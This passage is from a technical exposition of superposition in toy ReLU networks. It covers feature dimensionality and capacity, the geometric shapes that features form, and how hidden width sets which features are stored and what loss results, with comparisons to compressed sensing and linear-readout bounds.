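Feature 10 is only 4% as important as feature 1, so storing it is worth disturbing feature 1 only when collisions are rare. The calculation reproduces the order that Elhage and colleagues observed. The exact values would change if the pairs could use a bias or if other arrangements were allowed.

### When negative interference runs out

This scheme can't go beyond ten features. A space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive overlaps between them, and m perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. An eleventh feature in five dimensions therefore forces some positive interference. The five features in a plane also exceed their limit of four. The 32-feature network from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* kept 22 features in eight dimensions, which exceeds the limit of 16.

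A negative bias can remove small positive interference, but it also lowers the feature's output when the feature itself is active. If a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with a neighbour's and there is no bias, the neighbour causes a mean squared error of 0.0033 in the feature's output whenever the neighbour is active alone. A bias of −0.1 removes that error but adds one of 0.0093 whenever the feature itself is active. The two events are equally likely, so this bias lowers the loss only if at least three neighbours overlap with the feature by this amount.

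The network can undo most of the damage by lengthening the feature's direction. If ‖Wᵢ‖² rises to 1.15 and the dot product stays at 0.1, the feature's own error falls to about 0.0020, so the bias is worthwhile even with a single neighbour. Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases, with longer directions to compensate, in networks that store five features as a pentagon. No length reproduces every value exactly, though. In this example, the network outputs 1.05 for a value of 1 and 0 for any value below about 0.09.

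### Feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues combine length and overlap into one number, the dimensionality of feature i:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself, so it equals ‖Wᵢ‖² plus the overlap with all other features. A feature with its own dimension has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and a member of an antipodal pair has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If Wᵢ is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and Dᵢ is usually set to 0.

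This is the same quantity as the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues define:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Shi and colleagues show that multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the formula in terms of WᵀW, as the square of the diagonal entry in row i divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in that row.

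Dimensionality alone doesn't show whether a network stores a feature well. A very short direction perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, even though the network barely stores the feature, so Dᵢ is informative only together with the length. Dimensionality also leaves out the effect of the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and entry i of WᵀWx, the readout before the bias and ReLU. For an antipodal pair this is 1/2, the same score a linear probe would get on the two-feature network.

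The capacities of all n features add up to at most m. Each row of WᵀW is a vector in a space with one axis per feature, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and axis i. All the rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because W has only m rows. Of all the vectors in that subspace, the perpendicular projection of the unit vector along axis i makes the smallest angle with the axis. The squared cosine of that angle equals the squared length of the projection, so Cᵢ is at most that squared length. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

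Scherlis and colleagues also suggest using the squared shadow as a measure of capacity. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, it is the fraction of a feature's variance that the best linear readout explains. A linear readout of five dimensions can therefore explain at most five features' worth of variance, however the network arranges its directions.

### How a network divides its capacity

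Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed total capacity among the features. A feature's marginal benefit is the drop in loss from giving it slightly more capacity. When the loss is at its minimum, all features that share dimensions must have the same marginal benefit, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common level at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is already below that level at a capacity of 0.

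This argument makes two assumptions: extra capacity never increases the loss, and some weight matrix can produce every division of capacity within the limits. It doesn't give the actual amounts, because those depend on the loss. To calculate them, Scherlis and colleagues analysed the quadratic version of their own network, which is easier to solve than the ReLU output model. Its target is

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

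and the network approximates it by squaring each entry of h = Wx, adding the squares and then adding a bias. The coefficient vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i, although it sets the feature's contribution to the target rather than the weight of its error. The features are independent, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same kurtosis K. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. It is large for variables that are usually close to their mean and occasionally far from it, and it is 3 for a Gaussian.

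With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (K − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The two sums again describe benefit and interference. This network has no ReLU to remove negative interference, so the sign of an overlap doesn't matter. Sharing can still be worthwhile because high kurtosis gives the benefit more weight relative to the interference.

When every direction has its best length, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

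2 × [(K − 1)vᵢ / ((K − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If K is above 3, the marginal benefit falls as Cᵢ grows. The first bit of capacity given to a feature is then the most useful, so it can make sense to spread capacity over several features. If K is below 3, the marginal benefit rises with Cᵢ, and storing a feature fully or dropping it is always better than storing it partly. The m features with the largest vᵢ then get one dimension each, and the others get none. If K is exactly 3, the marginal benefit doesn't depend on Cᵢ, so capacity can be divided among equally important features in any way without changing the loss.

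For K above 3, the solution depends on a threshold λ, which takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m:

- if vᵢ is above λ, feature i gets its own dimension
- if vᵢ is below 2λ/(K − 1), it gets nothing
- in between, it gets Cᵢ = ((K − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(K − 3)

Sparsity matters here because it raises the kurtosis. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform over a range centred on zero has K = 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p < 0.6. If its non-zero values all have the same size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, K = 1/p, which is above 3 when p < 1/3. A feature with heavy tails can have a kurtosis above 3 without ever being zero.

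For a rough comparison with the ReLU experiment, the formula can be applied to twenty features with vᵢ = 0.7ⁱ in five dimensions. With dense uniform values, K is 1.8 and the first five features each get their own dimension. At p = 0.1, K is 18. Features 1 to 3 get their own dimensions, features 4 to 9 share the other two with capacities that fall from 0.82 to 0.03, and the last eleven get no capacity. At p = 0.01, only the first two features get their own dimensions, the next thirteen share the other three, and the last five get no capacity.

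Here too, the less important features start sharing dimensions first. But in the quadratic network, features 1 and 2 would keep their own dimensions however sparse the data became, whereas in the ReLU experiment even the most important feature eventually shared one. Scherlis and colleagues derive a similar result for a network in which all features but one are equally important. The exception has its own dimension at any kurtosis if it is at least (n − 1)/(m − 1) times as important as each of the others.

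Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold applies to the quadratic model and its independent, centred features, and isn't a general test for when sparse features share dimensions. It is hard to carry over to the ReLU network partly because capacity doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Two unit-length directions have a capacity of 0.8 each whether they are 60 or 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference at 120 degrees but, with no bias, none at 60 degrees. The ReLU network's loss, unlike the quadratic network's, therefore can't be written in terms of lengths and capacities alone.

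The two networks also group their features differently. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to exactly m only if the directions fall into balanced groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. A group is balanced if WWᵀ for that group alone is a multiple of the identity within its subspace. Ivanov and colleagues report that trained ReLU toy networks come close to using their full capacity. They illustrate the grouping with rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as an antipodal pair along a third dimension. The three hand signs have a capacity of 2/3 each and the two sides of the coin 1/2 each, for a total of 3.

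In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group. The network can divide capacity among them in any proportion, but each feature's squared length has to be proportional to its capacity. This constraint doesn't raise the quadratic model's loss, because the best lengths have that proportion anyway. The ReLU network often forms many small groups instead. The capacities in each group must add up to a whole number of dimensions, which helps explain why a feature's capacity stayed near 1/2 over so much of the ReLU phase diagram. But the network can scale the lengths in each group separately, which Scherlis and colleagues suggest helps it reduce its loss.

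Small groups make a network easier to interpret, because a researcher can rotate the hidden space so that each neuron responds to only a few features. If the features form one large group, they spread over many neurons under any rotation.

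## Identical features and the shapes they form

When features differ in importance, much of the way a network arranges them reflects their ranking. To remove this effect, Elhage and colleagues gave every feature an importance of 1 and the same activation probability p. They trained the ReLU output model with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, and varied only p. The features are then interchangeable, so differences between them can't explain any pattern in how the network stores them.

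Elhage and colleagues report that the number of features makes no difference as long as it is much larger than m, and that doubling m just doubles the number of features the network stores.

### Dimensions per feature

The squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² of all the feature directions add up to ‖W‖²_F, the sum of the squared entries of W. Since ‖Wᵢ‖² is close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for a dropped one, this sum is roughly the number of stored features, and m/‖W‖²_F is the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

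As the features become sparser and the network fits more of them in, this ratio falls, but the curve has flat stretches at 1 and at 1/2.

The ratio stays at 1 for dense data, where the ReLU network behaves like the linear model. When all features are equally important, the linear model's loss is the same for every choice of 30-dimensional subspace. WᵀW is then the projection onto the chosen subspace, and its diagonal entries add up to 30, so the ratio is 30/30 = 1. The network may give 30 features a dimension each, but it may also store 30 arbitrary mixtures of all 400 features, in which case a typical feature's squared length and dimensionality are both only 30/400, or 0.075.

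At 1/2, the network stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340. The same calculation as for two features in one dimension shows that pairs do better than dedicated dimensions once p is below about 4/7. Sixty is 2m, the largest number of directions that can fit in m dimensions with no positive overlaps, which helps explain why pairs persist over a wide range of p.

Elhage and colleagues also plotted the dimensionality Dᵢ of each feature separately, because an average can hide variation. Apart from the dropped features at 0, the points cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. They found that each fraction corresponds to a particular shape, with the features at its corners.

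### Where the fractions come from

Suppose k directions of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions. "Evenly" means that their squared projections onto any direction add up to the same total, λ. In matrix form,

Σⱼ WⱼWⱼᵀ = λI

Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. The diagonal entries on the left add up to k, because each direction has length 1, and those on the right add up to λd, so λ = k/d. The denominator of Dᵢ is the sum of the squared projections of all the directions onto Wᵢ, which is therefore also k/d. The numerator is 1, so

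Dᵢ = d/k

For five features in a plane, this gives 2/5. A regular pentagon confirms this. Each direction has two others 72 degrees away and two more at 144 degrees, so its squared overlaps with all five directions, including itself, add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, the reciprocal of which is 2/5.

| Shape | Features k | Dimensions d | Dᵢ = d/k | Overlaps with the other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
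| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 three times |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 twice |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33 twice, 0.14 twice, −0.33 once, −0.80 twice |

The pair, triangle and tetrahedron are all simplices, shapes with one more corner than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain them as projections that discard one direction. For example, if three features lie on perpendicular axes and the space is flattened along the direction (1, 1, 1), the ends of the axes become the corners of an equilateral triangle. This loses only the direction in which all three features are equally active, and that input is the least likely to occur when features are sparse.

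Turning the top face of a cube by 45 degrees gives a square antiprism. The cube also has eight corners in three dimensions, so its features would have a dimensionality of 3/8 too, and as Ivanov and colleagues point out, the fraction alone doesn't distinguish the two shapes. The ReLU gives a reason to prefer the antiprism, because a feature that is active alone causes less error there. In both shapes, the squared overlaps of a feature with the other seven add up to 5/3, but positive overlaps contribute 0.33 of that in the cube and 0.26 in the antiprism with the proportions used here.

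### Points on a sphere

The square antiprism is also the best-known sign that the network's task resembles the Thomson problem, which is to place a given number of equal electric charges on a sphere so that their total energy is as low as possible. Four charges form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube.

The resemblance comes from the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose all features are equally important, a fixed number of them have directions of length 1, the rest have length 0, and there is no bias. The benefit from stored features is then constant, and the arrangement affects only the interference:

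Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Each stored feature is a point on a sphere, and the sum acts as an energy that pushes nearby points apart. Unlike electric charges, which repel each other at any distance, two features at least 90 degrees apart contribute nothing to the sum. Three features in a plane can therefore bring it to zero either as a triangle or as an antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it. Any difference in loss between these two arrangements must come from inputs with two or more active features.

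Training also determines how many features the network represents, which makes the triangles and tetrahedra in the 400-feature experiment harder to explain. Two dimensions can hold three features as a triangle or four as two antipodal pairs. Both arrangements reproduce any stored feature that is active alone, but the pairs store one more. With directions of length 1 and no bias, two pairs have a lower loss than a triangle and a dropped feature whenever p is below 0.74, and above 4/7 it is better than either to give two features a dimension each and drop the others. Training may therefore have converged to triangles even though they aren't the best arrangement. A bias or different lengths could change the comparison at moderate p, but not for very sparse features.

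### Perpendicular blocks

The sphere in the experiment has 30 dimensions, but the shapes on it have at most three. Elhage and colleagues base their explanation on the absence of a cluster at 3/5 in the plot of feature dimensionality. On an ordinary sphere, five charges form a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would have an average dimensionality of 3/5, but the bipyramid instead appears as points at 2/3 and 1/2.

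This is because the triangle and the pair lie in perpendicular subspaces. Features in one don't overlap with features in the other, so each keeps the dimensionality it would have in its own smaller shape. Geometers call a shape built this way a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that good arrangements in many dimensions may often be products of one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes, as the bipyramid is.

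They also suggest that a network might benefit from this because features in different blocks can't interfere, so an input with many active features is less likely to cause many errors at once. For example, fifteen pentagons in perpendicular planes would store 75 features in 30 dimensions. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others would add up to 1.5, all from the other four features in its pentagon. If the network could spread the same total equally over all 74 other features, each overlap would be about 0.14 in size.

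Which is better depends on the bias and on how many features are active:

- Without a bias, the pentagons are better even when one feature is active, because most of their overlap is negative. For equal-sized overlaps, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that the signs are roughly balanced once there are more than m + 1 directions. If half the overlap is positive, a feature that is active alone causes about four times as much squared error as in a pentagon.
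- With a bias, the equal spread is better for a feature that is active alone. A bias of about −0.15 removes almost all of its small positive overlaps, and with suitably longer directions the remaining error is about a third of the best a pentagon can do.
- With several active features, the small overlaps add up and can exceed the bias, causing errors in many outputs. At p = 0.05, nearly four of the 75 features are active on average.

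Small blocks should therefore be most useful at intermediate sparsity, and lose their advantage when features are so rare that they hardly ever occur together. This fits other toy experiments reviewed in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. When there are many features per dimension and few are active at once, trained networks tend to have small overlaps between all features and nearly the same slightly negative bias for each one.

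### Changing one corner of a pentagon

Features in a real network are unlikely to be interchangeable, so Elhage and colleagues tested how a shape changes when one of its features differs from the rest. They started with five features in two dimensions, all with importance 1 and p = 0.05, which the network stores as a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature was active.

The other four features moved away from that feature when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. This is expected from the loss, since a feature interferes with its neighbours only when it is active, so a rare feature can have close neighbours without adding much to the loss. Once the feature was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed, and the network dropped that feature and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs.

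By a rough calculation, dropping one of five equally common, very sparse features adds about 0.33p to the loss. A pentagon with directions of length 1 and no bias stores all five, but its positive overlaps add 0.32p, so the loss is almost the same. With a bias of −0.2 and squared lengths of 1.2, the pentagon's loss falls to about 0.09p. The pentagon is therefore worthwhile mainly because the network can adjust its bias and lengths.

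If the fifth feature is active with a smaller probability q, dropping it adds only q/3 to the loss, while the interference among the other four stays. The two losses are equal when q is a little under a quarter of p. This estimate assumes the pentagon stays regular and ignores inputs with several active features, so it won't give the exact threshold at p = 0.05.

The collapse is abrupt because the loss curves of two arrangements cross, as they do at the boundaries in the phase diagrams. Networks with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train than networks with three, and training often ended in the worse arrangement. Elhage and colleagues therefore fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the other solutions, which trace the higher-loss curve past the crossing.

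*Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that, at least in some cases, unequal features can be understood as stretching a regular shape until the network jumps to another. The paper has no general theory of unequal features, and its test changed only one feature in a very small network.

### What full capacity implies

*Spectral Superposition* tries to explain the shapes without solving the training problem. Ivanov and colleagues start from one assumption, that the network uses its full capacity:

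Σᵢ Dᵢ = m

Their main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. It is the sum of WᵢWᵢᵀ over all features, and it measures the features' total squared length along each direction in the hidden space. Reordering the features reorders the rows and columns of WᵀW but leaves F unchanged. The eigenvectors of F are the directions it stretches without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue λ, and all eigenvectors with the same λ form an eigenspace.

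The proof is short. Written in terms of F, the dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ), and therefore

Dᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ

This is the same limit on a feature's capacity that the projection argument gives, and these limits add up to exactly m over all features. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, every feature must reach its limit. That happens only if FWᵢ is a multiple of Wᵢ, which means that each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F.

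Because F is symmetric, eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features in different eigenspaces don't interfere. Within each eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, and Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ. If the k features in a d-dimensional eigenspace have equal length, Dᵢ = d/k. For a triangle and a perpendicular antipodal pair of unit-length features, F has an eigenvalue of 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis.

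Parts of this were already known. The limit WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ is a standard quantity called the leverage score, and Fred Zhang used it in a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues to explain why the dimensionalities add up to about m. Scherlis and colleagues had shown that full capacity requires balanced groups in perpendicular subspaces, and a balanced group is the same thing as a tight frame. Ivanov and colleagues add the eigenvalue description, a method for identifying shapes from the eigenspaces of WᵀW, and a much larger test of the assumption.

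The test used 3,200 trained networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions (m), and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The features' dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout. The total fell furthest below m for very sparse features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces. A further theorem bounds the share of such features. If the total is 1% below m, the features that are at least 10% below their own limits account for at most 10% of the sum of those limits.

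So the assumption is reasonable for these networks, and it explains why the observed fractions are so simple once the features have formed small groups, but not why they form such groups. Thirty perpendicular antipodal pairs with directions of length 1 all have the eigenvalue 2. Under the theorem, their 60 features all belong to one 30-dimensional eigenspace, and the theorem does not require that space to divide into pairs.

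Even in a plane, an arrangement can use the full capacity and still work badly. Four directions of length 1 at 0, 30, 90 and 120 degrees form a tight frame, and each has a dimensionality of 1/2, the same as in two antipodal pairs. But the first two have a positive overlap of 0.87, so each strongly activates the other's output. Dense networks can also use their full capacity while storing arbitrary mixtures of features. The theorem ignores the sign of an overlap, so the choice between such arrangements depends on the ReLU and the rest of the loss.

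Identifying a shape, even a simplex, requires examining the pattern of overlaps as well as counting features and dimensions. If d + 1 directions of equal length form a tight frame in d dimensions, they are a regular simplex in which some directions may have been reversed. For instance, three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees form a tight frame in a plane, but two of their three overlaps are +0.5, which the ReLU lets through. Ivanov and colleagues also show that, for identical features, some symmetric arrangements are fixed points at which training moves no feature between eigenspaces. A shape can therefore persist once it has formed, but this result does not show that training will lead to it.

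### How general the shapes are

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. They considered superposition itself likely to occur in real networks but were much less certain about the geometry. A replication at OpenAI included the plot of feature dimensionality, so the shapes are not an artefact of the original code, but the replication used the same kind of network and data.

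Even within that set-up, the clusters are not always clear. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, later looked briefly at what affects their clarity. The shapes often seemed cleaner when more features competed for the same dimensions, especially if the features were very sparse. Longer training also seemed to help. Blurred clusters are therefore only weak evidence against the shapes if the training run was short or few features were competing. Henighan and Olah said that understanding the effect would take more investigation.

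The data matters too. Correlated features can form clusters and rings in place of the regular shapes, as Prieto and colleagues found.

Changing the objective has a larger effect. The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, whose loss doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap, forms one large block instead of small shapes. Fifteen pentagons and a single block of 75 evenly spread features have the same total squared overlap. If their directions also have the same length, the quadratic network's loss is the same for both, but the ReLU network's loss can be lower for one than for the other.

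## Ten thousand features: how width sets representation and loss

The small shapes in the last section came from networks with few features per dimension. When thousands of features share a few hundred dimensions, each overlaps slightly with nearly all the others, and the network's loss depends on averages over those overlaps. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this case in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They trained the ReLU output model on n = 10,000 equally important features and varied the number of hidden dimensions m, which they call the width.

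All n features had the same activation probability p, and active features took values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The average number of active features is E = pn. In the main experiment E was 50, so p was 0.005. Training ran for 30,000 steps on fresh data with no penalty on the weights. Guo and colleagues divide the loss by n, so it is the mean squared error per feature.

### Stored and dropped features

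In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with direction vectors of length of order 1 and the other with vectors of almost zero length. The biases split the same way. Since the features are interchangeable, the data doesn't determine which ones the network drops.

As m increased, the stored group grew until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues call the width at which this happens the critical width, m*. They count the stored features with

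r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

which equals k if k directions have the same length and the rest have none. The fraction r/n reaches 1 without a jump, unlike the sudden switches in the phase diagram for two features. The loss curve bends at about the same width. Below m* the loss falls slowly as the network gets wider, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

The networks stored more than m features at every width, so features shared dimensions even in networks that dropped some. The number of features per dimension was highest near the transition. With E = 50, Guo and colleagues class networks with m of at least 350 as storing every feature, which is about 29 features per dimension at m = 350.

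The best bias for a dropped feature is its mean value, here 0.005, but in trained networks these biases usually ended up negative. Once the bias is negative, the feature's output is zero and training no longer changes the bias. The negative bias adds only p² = 0.000025 per feature to the loss, compared with about 0.0067 from dropping the feature.

### Treating interference as noise

To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues replace the trained network with a simpler one. It stores r features, all with directions of length s and the same bias b, and gives the others a length of zero. The output for a stored feature is then

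ReLU(s²(xᵢ + ηᵢ) + b)

where ηᵢ is the interference, the sum of the other stored features' values, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and Wᵢ. On a typical input ηᵢ is a sum of many small terms, some positive and some negative, so they treat it as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. If the mean were not zero, the bias could correct for it.

The variance of this noise is the product of three numbers:

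- the number of stored features that are active
- the mean square of an active value, which is 4/3 here
- the mean squared cosine between two stored directions

Only the mean squared cosine depends on how the network arranges its directions, and it has a minimum. The matrix of all r² cosines has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to r. At most m of them are non-zero, so their squares, and therefore the squares of the matrix's entries, add up to at least r²/m. Subtracting the r diagonal entries and dividing by the r(r − 1) others gives

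mean squared cosine ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

This is the Welch bound. Tight frames, the evenly spread sets of directions from the last section, reach it exactly. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average for random directions. The approximation assumes the network reaches the bound.

If a network stores all 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical cosine between two feature directions is about 0.03. With 50 features active, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with an average active value of 1. In 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.81, and the noise would obscure most of the signal.

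Training still has to set s and b. For every active feature there are about 200 inactive ones, all of which receive noise that their outputs should not show. Suppressing nearly all of this noise requires a bias several standard deviations below zero. For very sparse features, the best number of standard deviations is about √(2 log(n/E)), where log is the natural logarithm. As with the pentagon, the negative bias also lowers the outputs of active features, and longer directions only partly correct this. For feature values between 0 and 2, the remaining mean squared error on an active feature is about a quarter of the squared bias.

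Multiplying this error by the probability E/n that a feature is active, and using 4E/(3m) for the variance of the noise, gives the loss when every feature is stored:

L ≈ (2/3) · E² log(n/E) / (mn)

One factor of E comes from the number of active features whose values the network gets slightly wrong, and the other comes from the noise each of those features receives.

### The critical width

If the network stores only r features, just a fraction r/n of the active features cause interference. The loss per stored feature is then proportional to r, and the total over all stored features is proportional to r². Dropping a feature costs about (4/3)E/n at any width. Adding the two parts gives

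L(r) ≈ (r/n) · (2/3) E² r log(n/E) / (n²m) + (1 − r/n) · (4/3) E/n

The loss is lowest at r = mn / (E log(n/E)), or at r = n if that value exceeds n. The network therefore stores everything once m reaches

m* ≈ E log(n/E)

This is twice the width at which storing a feature adds as much loss, on average, as dropping it. Storing one more feature also adds noise to the readings of all the others, so storing the last few features lowers the total loss only in a wider network.

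For n = 10,000 and E = 50, log(n/E) is 5.3 and the critical width is about 265. The table shows the results of these formulas at three widths. Its last column is for a network that gives each stored feature its own dimension and drops the other features.

| Width m | Features stored | Loss, relative to storing nothing | Loss without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3,800 | 81% | 99% |
| 265 | all 10,000 | 50% | 97% |
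| 1,000 | all 10,000 | 13% | 90% |

Doubling the average number of active features from 50 to 100 raises the critical width to about 460. At a fixed width above that, the loss is about 3.5 times as high as with 50 active features.

The constants in these formulas are only approximate. The formula gives a critical width of 265, while the trained networks that Guo and colleagues class as storing everything start at 350. The coefficient of 1 in front of E log(n/E) is also specific to values between 0 and 2. For values with a mean of 1 and a variance of σ², it becomes 4σ²/(1 + σ²), which would mean a critical width of zero if every active feature had the same value. This coefficient increases with the variance, but in the trained networks the critical width is lower when the values vary more. Solving the approximation numerically, without the final simplifications, gives the right trend. The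 dependence on E and n has better support. When Guo and colleagues divided the width by E log(n/E), the transitions for different values of E occurred at about the same ratio.

Above the critical width, the predicted loss is slightly too high. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions must have the same length. Its mean squared cosine reached the Welch bound, as the prediction assumed, but the noise was not quite Gaussian. Large positive values, which get past the bias, were rarer than in a Gaussian with the same variance. Replacing the Gaussian with the measured cosines gave the correct loss. Training therefore still finds some useful structure in the directions, although its effect shrinks as m/n becomes small.

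### Unequal activation probabilities

Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^ε. For ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most common feature is active about five times as often as the average one. The networks stored the most common features first. As ε increased, the critical width rose and the loss fell.

The critical width rises because the benefit of storing a feature depends on how often that feature is active, while the noise in its readout depends mainly on how often other features are active. Storing a rare feature brings little benefit, and its readout is about as noisy as any other feature's, so it is worth storing only when the network is wide enough to keep the noise low.

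The original approximation can't explain the lower loss. When it includes every feature, its limiting formula depends only on the average activation probability, so it gives the same loss for every ε. In the trained networks, more common features took up a larger share of the hidden dimensions and received less interference, so they needed less correction. Their biases were closer to zero and their direction vectors were slightly shorter. A calculation for small differences in probability gives the correct sign for all of these changes but overestimates their size.

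The transition disappears when the probabilities are very unequal. It remained clear only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, tested with one active feature on average, lengths varied smoothly from common to rare features even in narrow networks, with no clear division between stored and dropped features.

### An earlier solution for identical features

Two years earlier, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, had solved the model for many identical features by assuming that the network treats them all alike. Their networks had up to 8,192 features and used separate matrices to compress and reconstruct them. The product of the two matrices plays the role of WᵀW. As n grew, the product's diagonal entries became nearly equal, as did the biases, and no small group of off-diagonal entries dominated any row.

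The common diagonal entry, the common bias and the size of the noise then determine the loss. Training can adjust the first two freely, but the noise has a minimum that depends on m/n and p, for the same reason as in the Welch bound.

Cowsik and colleagues tested this by building weights by hand. They took m columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and used them to construct a product matrix with the least possible noise. The result has a repeating pattern like a Persian rug's. It looks nothing like a trained network's weights, but after they optimised the diagonal entry and the bias, its loss was almost the same as a trained network's. Individual weights are therefore a poor guide to how well such a network works.

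For very sparse features, Cowsik and colleagues found that the loss per feature is proportional to p when m/n is much smaller than p. When m/n is much larger than p, the loss is about p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Since p = E/n, the second expression equals E²/(mn), which agrees with the later result.

Guo and colleagues add that a narrow network can keep some features and drop others even when the features are identical. This cannot be inferred from the loss curve alone, because the loss has a similar bend in their equal-length variant, which cannot drop features selectively.

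Cowsik and colleagues also proved that, for very sparse features, replacing the ReLU with another function of each output, or keeping only some of the outputs, can't do much better. The main remaining error is in the values of the active features. Each reading is the sum of a feature's value and noise, and no function of that sum can separate the two. A better decoder would have to use the whole hidden vector at once.

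### Compressed sensing and linear readouts

Compressed sensing uses a decoder of this kind. Suppose at most k of the n features are active. Among all feature vectors that would produce the observed hidden vector h, the decoder selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With a suitable compression matrix, this recovers every such input exactly, and the number of dimensions needed is at most proportional to

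k log(n/k)

This is the critical width with k in place of E, but it describes a much stronger kind of success. According to the formulas above, the toy network at the critical width still has about half the loss of a network that stores nothing.

The requirement is very different if the decoder has to be linear. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied a single fixed linear readout that has to recover each of n features to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and the readout may use different directions from the ones that store the features. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough and that at least a constant times (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary, where the constants depend on ε.

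Garg and colleagues show that a width of k² log n is enough by using nearly perpendicular directions. Together, k active features can't cause an error larger than about ε if no two directions overlap by more than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√m, where m is the width, so reducing them to ε/k takes a width that grows as k².

The lower limit is harder to prove because a feature's readout direction can differ from its storage direction. Two storage directions can then overlap strongly without causing interference, as long as each is perpendicular to the other feature's readout direction. Garg and colleagues therefore look at the matrix of responses, which records how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its rank is at most m, the number of hidden dimensions. A low-rank matrix with 1s on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal, and the same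 is true of the smaller matrix for any sufficiently large subset of the features. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some readout must receive substantial interference, all with the same sign, from at least k other features. An input that activates k of those features makes the readout wrong.

The k log(n/k) and k² results are consistent because they apply to different decoders. Compressed sensing, which gives the k log(n/k) result, searches for a sparse solution for each hidden vector, while a linear readout, which gives the k² result, applies the same weights to every hidden vector.

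The toy network's decoder is much closer to a linear readout, since it adds only a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that these additions hardly increase the number of features that can be recovered. Yet in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, storing every feature is worthwhile at a width of only about E log(n/E). The results differ because Garg and colleagues require a small error for every feature on every allowed input, while training minimises the average squared error over random inputs.

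Suppose k features are active with a value of 1, and each overlaps with the feature being read by about 1/√m. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and the interference is k/√m. On a random input, the signs are mixed and the interference is typically about √(k/m). For k = 50 and m = 1,000, these values are 1.6 and 0.22. To keep the interference small, m has to be much larger than k² in the worst case, but only much larger than k on typical inputs. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that apparently conflicting bounds often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error.

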